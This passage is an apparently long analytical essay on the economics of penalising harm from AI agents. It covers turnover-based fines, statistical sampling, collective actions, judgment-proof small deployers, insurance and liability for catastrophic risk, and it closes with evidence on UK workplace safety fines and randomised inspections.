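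| Whole practice, 3% cap | 3% of €2 billion | Up to €60 million | Up to 3 times |
| Whole practice, 10% cap | 10% of €2 billion | Up to €200 million | Up to 10 times |

Even if all 400 complainants proved their cases, as the per-case figure assumes, Deployer A would pay far less than the €6 million it saves on safeguards. For a penalty per proven case to equal the total harm, it would have to be €50,000 for each €5 overcharge, which no court would accept. A penalty per violation would equal the harm at €5, or at €100 if authorities punish one such practice in 20 and the fine has to make up for the other 19.

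Counting every violation can produce absurd totals. California lets its prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each unfair business practice, so the maximum for 4 million overcharges would be $10 billion, several times Deployer A's annual sales. Judges avoid this by choosing a smaller sum per violation. In 2022 a Californian appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each communication. Legislators sometimes change how violations are counted. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a claim under the state's biometric privacy law arises each time a firm scans a worker's fingerprint without proper consent. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion. Illinois changed the law the next year so that each person counts once.

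Even in simple cases, the size of a per-violation penalty depends on what counts as one violation. The AA's refund of £760,000 amounts to about 250,000 fees of £3, paid by some 80,000 people. A penalty of £100 per violation would total about £8 million if the CMA counted customers and £25 million if it counted fees.

An authority can impose a turnover-based fine on the whole practice without establishing each person's loss. It has to prove that the practice existed and then weighs how many people it affected. The AA's fine came to roughly £50 per affected customer, more than five times the average loss. The cap on a small firm's fine can still be far below the harm. If a start-up with sales of €10 million ran an agent that took €5 from each of 4 million people, a cap of 10% would limit the fine to €1 million, or 5% of the €20 million taken.

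### What a sample of 1,000 transactions can show

Copies of an agent share a model, instructions and price data, so they usually share any fault. An inspector may therefore find it easy to prove a harm that is too small for any one victim to pursue.

Suppose Deployer A's agent handles 40 million transactions a year and overcharges on 10% of them. An inspector who draws 1,000 at random will find about 100 overcharges. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

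**1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 1.9 percentage points**

The inspector can conclude that between 8.1% and 11.9% of transactions were wrong, which puts the total harm at roughly €16 million to €24 million. The formula for the percentage range does not include the total number of transactions, 40 million, so a sample of 1,000 would be almost as informative about a retailer a hundred times larger.

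Inspectors might not even need the firm's records. If they posed as customers and made 30 purchases, they would have a 96% chance of being overcharged at least once. The firm would also find it hard to argue that it could not have known about the fault, because a manager who checked 30 sales against the price list would very probably have found it. The Competition and Markets Authority tells firms to act especially quickly on faults when an agent deals with large numbers of people.

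A random sample usually misses rare faults, as it would have missed Anthropic's intrusions. If the agent overcharges once in 10,000 transactions, a sample of 1,000 finds nothing about 90% of the time. For Deployer A, that rate would mean 4,000 overcharges totalling only €20,000. If each victim lost €5,000 instead, the total would again be €20 million, but people who lose €5,000 complain. Sampling works best for frequent small losses, which complaints are least likely to reveal.

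Both methods can fail when a fault is rare, small and repeated on an enormous scale. A payment company with 40 billion transactions and the same one-in-10,000 fault would also take €20 million from 4 million people. An inspector would need to check about 30,000 transactions for a 95% chance of finding one example, and about a million to estimate the total as closely as in the first example. A million checks are feasible for overcharging, because software can compare every charge with a price list. But if an agent wrongly refuses refunds, somebody may have to read the conversations. At five minutes each, one person would need two working weeks to read 1,000 and about 50 years to read a million.

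Copies of an agent also may not always behave alike. Reed and colleagues cite work on "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour changes as it interacts more. A provider may also replace the underlying model, so a sample taken in March may reveal little about the agent's behaviour in July. An agent can also treat groups of customers differently. If it overcharges only people who write in Polish, an inspector who tests it in German will miss the overcharging. Samples should therefore cover the whole period and every large group of customers, and the inspector should draw them rather than the firm.

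### Collecting millions of small claims

Proving the total harm does not by itself compensate the victims. The usual remedy is a collective action, in which one representative sues for all the victims and spreads the costs over their claims. In an opt-in action, victims must sign up, while an opt-out action covers everybody who does not withdraw. EU law lets consumer associations and similar bodies sue on behalf of consumers, but legislators excluded the opt-out approach from cross-border consumer cases, as the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) notes. If 1% of Deployer A's customers signed up, a high share for a loss of €5 each, their claims would total €200,000, probably less than the lawyers would cost. Juška (2016) similarly argues in *A More Forceful Collective Redress Schemes in the EU Competition Law* that the EU's rules on damages for competition violations are not designed to gather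 large groups of victims who each lost little.

Britain allows opt-out actions in competition cases, but rational apathy can still keep people from claiming compensation after a settlement. In one such case, the consumer campaigner Justin Gutmann alleged that train companies had made some passengers pay twice for part of a journey. Stagecoach South Western Trains settled for up to £25 million, or about £18 for each of the roughly 1.4 million passengers potentially eligible. Passengers claimed £216,500 in total (Legal Futures, *CAT approves £3.8m payment to charity from unclaimed damages*), which was less than it cost to distribute the money (Arnold & Porter, *The CAT’s Thinking on Settlement Fund Distribution*, 2025).

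For deterrence, what the firm pays matters more than who receives it. Because so few passengers claimed, Stagecoach had to pay only £10.2 million of the £25 million. If the settlement had sent all the unclaimed money to charity, the company would have saved nothing from the low take-up. The terms also gave the passengers' lawyers and funder a reason to hope for few claims, since they could recover their full costs only if many people did not claim, according to Legal Futures' *Train case lawyers will be paid more if fewer people claim damages*. Van den Bergh and Visscher had warned that representatives might pursue their own interests, and concluded that public enforcement is needed alongside collective actions.

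Firms also have little reason to fear losing at trial. In October 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected Gutmann's claim against three other operators. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *CAT Rejects Consumer Class Action Against Train Operators* (2025), this was only the second judgment on the merits of an opt-out case in the regime's ten years, and the class lost both. However, those two claims may simply have been weak.

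Victims have much less to do when a regulator orders refunds. The AA must repay customers automatically, to the card they used or by cheque. According to IBTimes UK's *Cleo AI Refunds* (2026), the FTC is sending Cleo's customers 2,124,796 PayPal payments of about $7 each, which they have 30 days to accept. Refunds like these work where the firm has a record of every payment, as Deployer A would. They work less well for people who wasted an hour arguing with an agent or whose data an agent leaked.

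Deterrence still depends on the fine added to the refund. If the AA gained the whole £760,000 from hiding the fee, and lost nearly £5 million when the CMA caught it, hiding the fee would have been profitable for any firm with less than about a 15% chance of being caught. Without the 40% discount for settling, that threshold would have been 10%. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, promised that "it will never pay to break the law", but in *Direct consumer enforcement*, Cochrane (2026), who runs consumer protection there, counts 20 investigations in 18 months. Nearly half of online businesses have hidden fees, so the chance of any one of them being caught must be far below 10%, although some firms will have changed their prices after reading about the AA.

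A court can order a firm to surrender its profits without identifying the victims, because the order depends only on the firm's gain. German law lets consumer associations sue for the profits of unfair practices that harm many buyers. Few associations have tried, because the state receives the money and an association that loses may have to pay legal costs. For many years they also had to prove intent, which would seldom be possible for an agent's pricing error. A firm can also gain much less than its customers lose. For example, an agent that keeps people waiting for a refund may save the firm a few cents for each hour they wait.

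Statistical evidence could support any of these remedies if courts accept it, and the US Supreme Court has ruled both ways. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) it refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions separately. It also rejected a plan to try a sample of the claims and apply the result to the rest. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) it let workers at a meat plant use an average from 744 filmed observations to show how long they spent putting on protective gear, because their employer had not recorded that time.

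An agent's victims look more like the meat workers than the Wal-Mart employees, who could not show a common cause, because one system with one set of instructions set all their prices. A sample still cannot identify which customers lost €5, and a court that insists on individual proof will award nothing to people who kept no receipt. A fine on the whole practice can be set without identifying them. Under the reasoning in *Tyson*, a deployer that kept no logs of its agent's sales would also struggle to object to an estimate of the harm based on test purchases.

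## Deployers who cannot pay

Deployer A makes about €60 million in profit a year, so it could use four months' profit to repay the €20 million that its agent overcharged. But many firms that use AI agents are far smaller, and a single accident could cost other people much more than such a firm owns.

### Losses beyond a firm's assets

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this affects its choices. Someone with $30,000 regards an accident that costs others $100,000 in the same way as one that costs them $30,000, because either would take everything. In the accident model, if y stands for the firm's assets, the firm chooses the spending on precautions, x, that minimises

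**x + q(x) × p × min(h, y)**

The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Once the harm exceeds the assets, the firm has no financial reason to limit further harm.

A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. It may spend too little on safety, and it may build the plant when a coal-fired one would have been better for society.

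Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish firms that cannot pay from firms that are not caught, two problems that economists had often treated as the same. An authority can offset a low probability of sanction by raising the fine, but it can't collect money that a firm doesn't have.

### Deployer B

Deployer B is an invented company of 30 people that maintains computer systems for dental clinics. It has annual sales of €4 million and assets of €300,000. Its AI agent installs updates on the clinics' machines overnight and can delete files. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent will wipe patients' records at all the clinics, causing €10 million of harm. Safeguards (trial runs on a copy of each system, separate backups and a technician's approval for every deletion) would cost €50,000 a year and remove the risk.

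The safeguards are worth having because they prevent an expected €100,000 of harm a year (1% of €10 million). But Deployer B can lose only its €300,000, so its own expected loss is €3,000 a year. Even if a court were certain to make it pay after an accident, it would save an average of €47,000 a year by going without safeguards. Liability would give it enough reason to buy them only if it had at least €5 million in assets. Experience is unlikely to change the owners' minds, since they have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an accident.

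The multiplier does not help here, because at a sanction probability of 5% the formula h/p gives a fine of €200 million, more than 600 times what Deployer B owns.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, objects that Shavell's model ignores future profits and everything else that owners lose in a bankruptcy. The prospect of those losses might make a small firm more careful. If Deployer B earns 3% on its sales and its owners expect ten more years of profit, an accident would cost them €1.2 million on top of the €300,000. One per cent of that €1.5 million total is €15,000, still far less than €50,000.

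The type of liability matters too. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless. Shavell finds the problem milder under negligence, because proper care then removes the firm's whole liability, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that strict liability can induce more care than negligence when care costs money. If an accident bankrupts the firm, the money it spent on care would have gone to its victims anyway, which makes care cheaper. For Deployer B, with a 1% chance of an accident, the expected saving on €50,000 of safeguards is only €500.

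### What the small-firm rule does to Deployer B

If a law with the AI Act's caps required these safeguards, an authority could fine Deployer B in any year it lacked them, not only in the one year in 100 when the accident happens. Small firms face the lower of the two maximums, so the cap would be 3% of €4 million, or €120,000.

| Penalty | Most that Deployer B could pay | Sanction probability at which safeguards pay for themselves |
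|---|---|---|
| Liability after an accident | €300,000, but only if the accident happens | None is enough |
| Fine for missing safeguards, small-firm cap | €120,000 | 42% |
| Fine for missing safeguards, ordinary cap of €15 million | €300,000 | 17% |

Fining Deployer B before any harm occurs therefore deters it better than liability afterwards, but the required 42% yearly chance of a fine is far higher than the yearly detection rates estimated for cartels. Abolishing the small-firm rule would lower the required chance only to 17%, because Deployer B could never pay most of a €15 million fine. If inspectors visited one in five such companies each year and always fined those without backups, they would deter Deployer B under the ordinary cap but not under the small-firm cap.

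The small-firm rule protects Deployer B from ruin, but it also gives the same €120,000 cap to a restaurant with equal sales whose agent only takes table bookings. A cap that rose with the harm an agent could do would be higher for Deployer B than for the restaurant, but it would lead to disputes about how large that harm is.

A fine imposed after an accident may also leave less for the victims. If Deployer B paid the state €120,000, €180,000 would remain for dental practices and patients who had lost €10 million, unless insolvency law put the victims' claims ahead of the fine.

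### Why agents widen the gap

Dangerous activities used to require capital. Shavell's electricity company had at least $100 million, and a firm that ships oil needs a tanker, which its creditors can sell. Deployer B rents its agent by subscription and owns little except laptops and a bank balance. The agent does the overnight work of dozens of technicians and has the passwords to every clinic, so its mistakes can cost far more than the company is worth.

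More capable agents will widen the gap between the harm a deployer can cause and the assets it has to pay for that harm. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes a risk that grows as agents receive more autonomy and access to real systems. Copying agents widens the gap further, since running an agent for 2,000 clinics instead of 200 takes hardly any more staff or equipment. Ten times as many clinics could lose their records, while Deployer B's assets might only double.

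Firms can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. Deployer B's owners could borrow €250,000 against the company's assets and pay themselves the money. Secured lenders are usually repaid before accident victims, so only €50,000 would remain at risk, and the expected cost of liability would fall from €3,000 a year to €500. If the law put victims ahead of these lenders, banks would have a reason to ask about backups before lending. They would probably also charge every small firm more for credit, including firms that harm nobody.

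A large company can get the same protection by putting its agent into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts seldom make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts to accident victims, but EU fines are harder to escape this way. EU competition law applies to the "undertaking", the whole economic unit, which usually includes a parent that controls the subsidiary. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this concept to GDPR fines in a case about the Danish furniture chain ILVA. Prosecutors had asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner based on the whole group's turnover, but a Danish court counted only ILVA's own turnover and fined it 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice held that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine.

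The AI Act also refers to undertakings, without defining the term. Freshfields believes that the Act's fines for model providers depend on the whole group's sales. If the same is true for deployers, and Deployer A moved its sales agent into a subsidiary with sales of €4 million, the cap for most duties would stay at €60 million instead of falling to €120,000. The small-firm rule would not apply, because the EU's definition of a small business counts the staff and sales of a majority owner. But a higher cap is useful only if the parent has to pay. A €60 million fine addressed to a subsidiary with €300,000 in the bank would yield at most €300,000.

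The undertaking also does not include independent contractors. If Deployer A hired an unrelated company of Deployer B's size to run its sales agent, the contractor's fine would be capped based on its own turnover. Deployer A could still be fined for its own breaches, so the law needs to give firms that outsource an agent some duty to check who is running it.

### Making the provider pay

An agent's provider usually has more money than its deployer. If the provider had to pay for the €10 million harm, Deployer B's account would cost it €100,000 a year on average. The provider could avoid that by requiring a person's approval before the agent deletes files in bulk, or by charging more to deployers that keep no backups. Trout reports growing agreement among legal scholars, with many caveats, that AI developers can reduce losses more cheaply than users or operators can.

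Shavell's condition for this remedy is that the party who pays can control the party who causes the harm. A provider can set what its agent may do, but it cannot easily check whether Deployer B's backups work. If it charged all its small customers the same risk surcharge, careful customers would pay for careless ones. Some providers are also small, and a deployer that runs a freely downloadable model may have no commercial tie to any provider.

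Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection, that strict liability may make insurance against injury so much more expensive for the people it protects that the gain in safety is not worth the price. Compensation through the courts is costly. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, cites a survey in which American victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out. Geistfeld's objection is weakest where a provider could prevent the harm cheaply, as with bulk deletions, because there would then be few claims to pay.

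### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would replace a rare payment that Deployer B could not make with a yearly premium that it could afford. An insurer covering the full €10 million would charge about €100,000 a year plus its own costs if Deployer B had no safeguards, and very little if it had them. Deployer B would then spend €50,000 on safeguards to avoid the larger premium. But it would not buy this cover voluntarily, because 97% of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay itself.

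The remedy works only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. If it can't, Deployer B pays the same premium whether or not it takes care and loses nothing in an accident, so even its €3,000 incentive to take care disappears. An insurer can test whether an agent's settings block bulk deletions more easily than it can judge how attentively a technician approves them.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, lists cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. He still favours requiring only the largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes, and expects much less benefit from insurance for small, frequent accidents.

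Firms may also struggle to get insurance. When Trout wrote, brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI accidents seen so far, and courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. But insurers were adding exclusions for AI, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing one for generative AI. Policies also limit how much they pay for a single error. With a limit of €1 million, €9 million of the clinics' and patients' losses would remain uninsured, however many of them sued.

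*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) builds on economists' conditions for an insurable risk, including random losses, a bounded maximum loss and an affordable premium. EconoFact, an American economics site, attributes insurers' caution partly to a lack of reliable data on AI incidents. Insurers also normally rely on accidents happening independently, but a fault in one popular model could bring claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week. Until insurers are willing to sell cover, a law requiring it would in effect ban small firms from using agents.

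Clients can sometimes require insurance even when the law does not. Dental clinics could refuse to hire an uninsured maintenance company, just as large businesses expect AI developers to be insured. Shavell argues that compulsory insurance tends to do more harm than good when a firm's only victims are its customers, who can take the danger into account when they buy. Patients did not choose Deployer B and have probably never heard of it, so they cannot take its danger into account.

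### Bonds and minimum assets

An authority could instead require every firm that runs a risky agent to hold a minimum amount of assets, or to deposit a bond that would go to victims after an accident. For Deployer B, the sum would have to be at least €5 million to make safeguards worth buying, because 1% of that is €50,000, the yearly cost of running the agent safely. A bond that large would equal fifteen months' sales, so Deployer B would almost certainly have to stop using an agent that it could run safely.

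Shavell shows that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm, because requiring the full amount shuts out too many firms that could do the work safely. But where insurers can't observe care, a minimum asset requirement can work better than compulsory insurance. In one of his examples, an accident that would cause a loss of 100 has a 15% chance of happening, and a precaution costing 2.49 cuts that chance to 10%. Someone with assets of 50 takes the precaution because it reduces their expected liability by 2.50, but someone with assets of 20 does not, because it reduces theirs by only 1.

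A minimum asset requirement of 50 excludes the poorer person, and the richer one still takes the precaution. An insurance requirement would exclude the poorer person only if each person's assets and cover had to total about 87. The richer person would then pay a premium of more than 3.66, leaving less than 46.34 to lose. The precaution would be worth at most 2.32 to that person, who would stop taking it.

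Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, change Shavell's model so that people control the size of an accident but not its likelihood. They find that completely banning judgment-proof people from the activity can then be the best policy. The model fits AI agents whose deployers choose how many systems or how much money the agents can access. A law could limit that access instead of banning small firms. If Deployer B's agent could reach only one clinic's files at a time, an accident would be small enough for the company to pay for.

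### Approval, withdrawal and personal liability

Prior approval does not depend on what a firm owns. If Deployer B had to demonstrate its backups before it could switch on the agent, its €300,000 would no longer matter. Shavell notes that such a rule is only as good as the regulator's knowledge of which precautions work. Like other duties, it also does not limit how much a firm uses its agent. An authority with few staff could hardly inspect every small company that uses an agent, but it could approve the agent itself, on condition that it has settings such as a block on bulk deletions. Providers would need fresh approval after significant changes, and frequent updates would make that slow and expensive.

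Even a firm with no savings can lose its future business if it is ordered to withdraw from the market. If an order closed Deployer B permanently, the owners would lose ten years of profit, or €1.2 million. The critical probability would then be about 4%, compared with 42% for the fine. A one-year closure would cost them €120,000, the same as the fine, so it would deter no better.

Several things weaken this threat in practice. An authority might hesitate to close a company over a missing backup when clinics depend on it for maintenance. Owners can also start again under a new name unless the order applies to them personally. And a company that is already failing has little future profit to lose, so the threat is weakest against the firms most tempted to save on safeguards.

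Personal liability for owners and directors would put their savings at risk as well as the company's assets, but it would still leave most of the harm uncovered. If Deployer B's owners had €700,000 between them, the total at stake would be €1 million, or an average of €10,000 a year. The effect on their conduct could be larger than this average suggests because people fear losing their homes, but some careful people would refuse to run such a business. Shavell also considers criminal penalties for people whose assets are too small to deter them, and notes that prison is expensive for society. Prison would also be a harsh response to an accident unless the owners had ignored a known danger.

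### Whether the largest AI companies could pay

The biggest providers can easily pay a fine of 3% of turnover, so inability to pay becomes a problem for them only with much larger harms. In 2025, Trout examined whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for a single company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, that many AI start-ups could not, and that for OpenAI and Anthropic it would depend on whether investors were willing to put in more money.

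Trout's figures for the start-ups are already out of date. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's October filing for a stock market listing shows $131 billion on hand, more than six times the amount in Trout's test. The filing also shows commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers might compete with victims for whatever was left.

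Insurance would add little to what deployers could pay. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025), though one person told the newspaper that the true figure was much lower. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle copyright lawsuits, which are a far more ordinary risk than a catastrophe.

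Friedman (2025, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*) puts the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion and warns that an AI system might help release something worse. Anthropic's $131 billion is less than 1% of that cost. Suppose a company with that much money ran a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $16 trillion disaster. Society should be willing to spend up to $16 billion a year to remove the risk, but the company's expected loss would be only $131 million a year. If its shareholders also stood to lose a business worth $1 trillion, their expected loss would still be less than a tenth of society's.

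Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its technology could put humanity at risk, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so the share price will not reflect most of the harm such a disaster would do to other people.

Trout doubts, however, that AI companies take too little care mainly because they lack assets. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and he gives more weight to the race for market share. He may be right about accidents that the companies could survive, but the calculation above suggests that ability to pay still matters a great deal for the largest ones.

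### Charging for catastrophes in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay before a catastrophe, while they still can. He would let courts add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victims' losses, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also calls for strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities.

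A simplified example with invented figures shows how punitive damages might be calculated. An agent breaks into a hospital's computers and does €2 million of damage. Experts estimate that one such incident in 1,000 would turn into a catastrophe costing €500 billion, of which the provider could pay €100 billion. Dividing the €400 billion it could not pay by 1,000 gives punitive damages of €400 million. If the provider paid that after every smaller incident, it would on average bear the full cost of the risk it was taking.

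In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and that doing so might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Trout adds that smaller harms that predict catastrophes may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates would vary widely, giving companies such an unclear signal that they might invest in lawyers instead of safety. The hospital example supports this last objection, because the right sum would be €40 million instead of €400 million if the true figure were one incident in 10,000.

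Weil accepts part of the criticism. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, so he expects legislators would have to change the law. He also concedes that the scheme would work badly if companies expected few small accidents before a large one. And a company might prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger, for example by blocking break-ins at hospitals but leaving the agent just as able to attack power grids. He proposes basing the damages on how closely the two risks move together, so that a company gains most from precautions that reduce both.

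Other lawyers think that liability should only fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that AI companies do not pay for the risks they create. But he concedes in a post for the research institute LawAI that courts could not sensibly make one company pay for the harm that follows when its progress pushes competitors to rush.

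The proposal would do nothing about Deployer B, which could not pay even the ordinary damages. It also works only if the provider still has enough money after the smaller accident to pay the extra sum. A duty-based fine for missing safeguards works similarly and does not require an accident first, but its cap is not tied to the size of the catastrophe.

Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee before each large training run, based on the danger of the planned model, and act as the insurer of last resort. To estimate the danger, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and reward honest answers. It could calculate each developer's fee without using that developer's answers, so the developer would have no reason to understate the risk. Trout notes that the American scheme for nuclear plants based its fees only on a plant's maximum power output, so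 operators could not lower them by running a plant more safely. The survey method has had few real tests, and Trout acknowledges that developers might collude.

Friedman would make the other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible one could not, with riskier companies paying a larger share. Each would then have a reason to watch its competitors and to share safety research with them. But if five companies could each pay $131 billion, together they would cover only about 4% of a $16 trillion loss.

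## What larger fines have done to company conduct

In the model, a firm takes more care when its expected penalty rises. This is hard to test on real companies because governments rarely raise fines for some firms but not others. The closest thing to a test of turnover-based penalties began in 2016, when courts in England and Wales started scaling fines for workplace safety offences to the offender's turnover.

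### Safety fines in England and Wales

The Sentencing Council, which writes guidance for judges, sorts firms into bands by annual turnover. Micro firms have sales of up to £2 million, small firms up to £10 million, medium firms up to £50 million, and large firms more. Under the guideline, which took effect on 1 February 2016, a judge rates how much the firm was to blame and how much harm it risked, then finds the range of fines in the table for the firm's band. Turnover therefore affects the fine itself, not only the cap as in the AI Act.

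The Council compared 161 prosecutions in the 16 months to October 2015 with 129 in the 16 months from February 2016. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, supplied the cases.

| Turnover of the firm | Median fine before | Median fine after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £10 million | £20,100 | £45,200 | 2.2 times |
| £10 million to £50 million | £20,000 | £100,000 | 5 times |
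| Above £50 million | £25,000 | £370,800 | 15 times |

Before 2016, a company's size hardly affected the typical fine. Afterwards it had a large effect, though the new fines were still small compared with the caps in EU law. A fine of £370,800 is 0.7% of turnover for a firm with sales of £50 million, and a smaller share for a larger firm.

The Council warns that the later cases may have been more serious. Magistrates, who hear the less serious cases, also gained the power to impose unlimited fines in March 2015. This probably explains little of the increase for large firms, since the worst cases went to the higher courts, which could always impose unlimited fines. Appeal judges seem to have accepted the new level. They reduced the fine in three of the five appeals the Council examined from before the guideline and in two of the seven from afterwards, but these are too few cases to prove much.

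If fines of this size deter, fewer workers should have been hurt. The 2014/15 figures come from HSE's *Health and Safety Statistics 2014/15* and an HSE bulletin (2015), and the 2018/19 figures come from HSE's *Health and safety at work* (2019). Most of the later figures come from an HSE bulletin (2025) and Ingham (2026), *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*.

| | 2014/15 | 2018/19 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
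|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers killed in accidents | 142 | 147 | 128 | 126 |
| Injuries that workers reported in a survey | 611,000 | 581,000 | 680,000 | 688,000 |
| Injuries that employers reported to the authorities | 76,000 | 69,000 | 59,000 | 58,000 |
| Convictions won by HSE | over 600 | 364 | about 236 | about 220 |

Worker deaths in Great Britain fell by 16 between 2014/15 and 2025/26. Annual counts of this size vary by about 12 in either direction by chance, so the fall could be luck. Deaths also fell more slowly than before. According to HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), 217 workers died in 2005/06. Deaths therefore fell 35% in the nine years to 2014/15 and 11% in the eleven years since.

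The survey count of injuries fell until 2018/19 and then rose, while employers' reports fell throughout. Higher fines give employers a motive to report less, but the early figures show no sign that they did. Survey injuries that kept people off work for more than seven days, which employers generally have to report, fell 9% between 2014/15 and 2018/19, from 152,000 to 138,000. Employers' reports fell by the same percentage. The pandemic, milder injuries or poorer reporting could each explain why the two counts diverged after 2018/19. Any improvement before the pandemic may also have been unrelated to fines, since HSE's *Historical picture* describes a downward trend in injury rates that began long before 2016.

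### Larger fines, fewer convictions

The guideline is also a poor test of higher expected penalties because the probability of a sanction fell as fines rose. HSE's convictions fell from 672 in 2015/16 to 570, 493 and then 361 in 2018/19, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern*, and have never recovered. The latest yearly figures, in Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), are 250 prosecutions, a conviction rate of 88% and £34.5 million in fines.

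HSE suggested that prosecutions fell early on because defence solicitors were contesting more cases and many inspectors were new to the job. The first reason fits economists' prediction that defendants spend more on resisting punishment when the stakes rise. But firms did not win more often in court, where the conviction rate stayed between 93% and 95% from 2015/16 to 2020/21, according to the law firm DWF's *HSE statistics and falling prosecutions*. The drop must therefore have come from fewer cases being brought or finished.

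Inspections also fell, from about 20,200 in 2014/15 to 14,600 in 2023/24, according to O'Neill (2025) in *FLATLINING*, an article for the campaigning magazine Hazards. At that rate, the average workplace under HSE can expect an inspection about once in 50 years. HSE (2026) reports that it made 14,927 proactive inspections in 2025/26, above its target of 14,000.

By a rough calculation, the two changes largely cancelled out. Before the guideline, the average fine on an organisation was £40,500, so 600 convictions would have brought in about £24 million a year. The £34.5 million in fines for 2025/26 was about 40% more, but British consumer prices rose by roughly as much over the same decade. Employers as a whole therefore face about the same expected fine in real terms as before.

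The average combines different changes for large and small firms. If convictions fell in the same proportion for every size of firm, the typical fine multiplied by the number of convictions rose more than fivefold in cash terms for large firms and fell by almost a fifth for small ones. Any deterrent effect should then appear in large firms, and national injury totals would dilute it. A 10% cut in deaths at large firms alone would not be detectable in a national count of deaths that varies by 12 a year through chance. The figures do make it unlikely that the guideline caused a dramatic improvement across the economy.

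A better study would compare injuries at firms on either side of the £50 million line before and after 2016. Another could compare England with Scotland, which has the same safety regulator but its own courts, although Scottish judges have sometimes consulted the English guideline. No published study appears to have done either. *Analysis of Penalties Imposed on Organisations for Breaching Safety and Health Regulations* (Arewa, Theophilus and colleagues, 2018) describes the fines in 2,217 cases from 2006 to 2016 but does not test what firms did next. It lists companies that were fined repeatedly, such as Balfour Beatty and BP. Merlin, which owns the Alton Towers theme park, paid £350,000 in 2012 after a visitor's death and £5 million in 2016 after a rollercoaster crash injured 16 people.

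Repeat fines for the same company are weak evidence that fines don't deter. A company with hundreds of sites will have more than one serious accident in a decade even if an earlier fine made it twice as careful. The Merlin case does show that a £350,000 fine was too little to prevent the crash, which happened before the new guideline came into force.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

Inspections have been tested better than fines, because an authority can choose at random whom to inspect. California does this in some dangerous industries. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, the economists David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces that the state had inspected at random with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it had not. In the following years, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries, and their injuries cost 26% less. The study found no loss of jobs or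 sales.

Because inspections were assigned at random, a general decline in injuries cannot explain the gap. But the study measures the combined effect of the visit, the inspector's advice and any fine, so it does not show how much the fine contributed. It also leaves out firms that became more careful because they heard about a nearby inspection, which would make the true effect larger.

More inspections do not always improve company conduct. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator to roughly double inspections at a random group of factories. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator rarely punished them, and average pollution hardly changed. This was partly because inspectors had already been choosing to visit the worst polluters, so the extra random visits mostly found milder offenders.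 The experiment raised the chance of noticing a violation but barely changed the later steps towards a penalty, and the sanction probability p stayed about the same.

The same four economists had more success with private auditors in Gujarat, whom factories had previously chosen and paid. In the experiment, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they checked, mainly the dirtiest, cut their pollution. This is good evidence for the proposal by Bova and co-authors that a government must check auditors' work, though it comes from smokestacks, where a second reading can show whether the auditor was right.

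### Punishment that other firms notice

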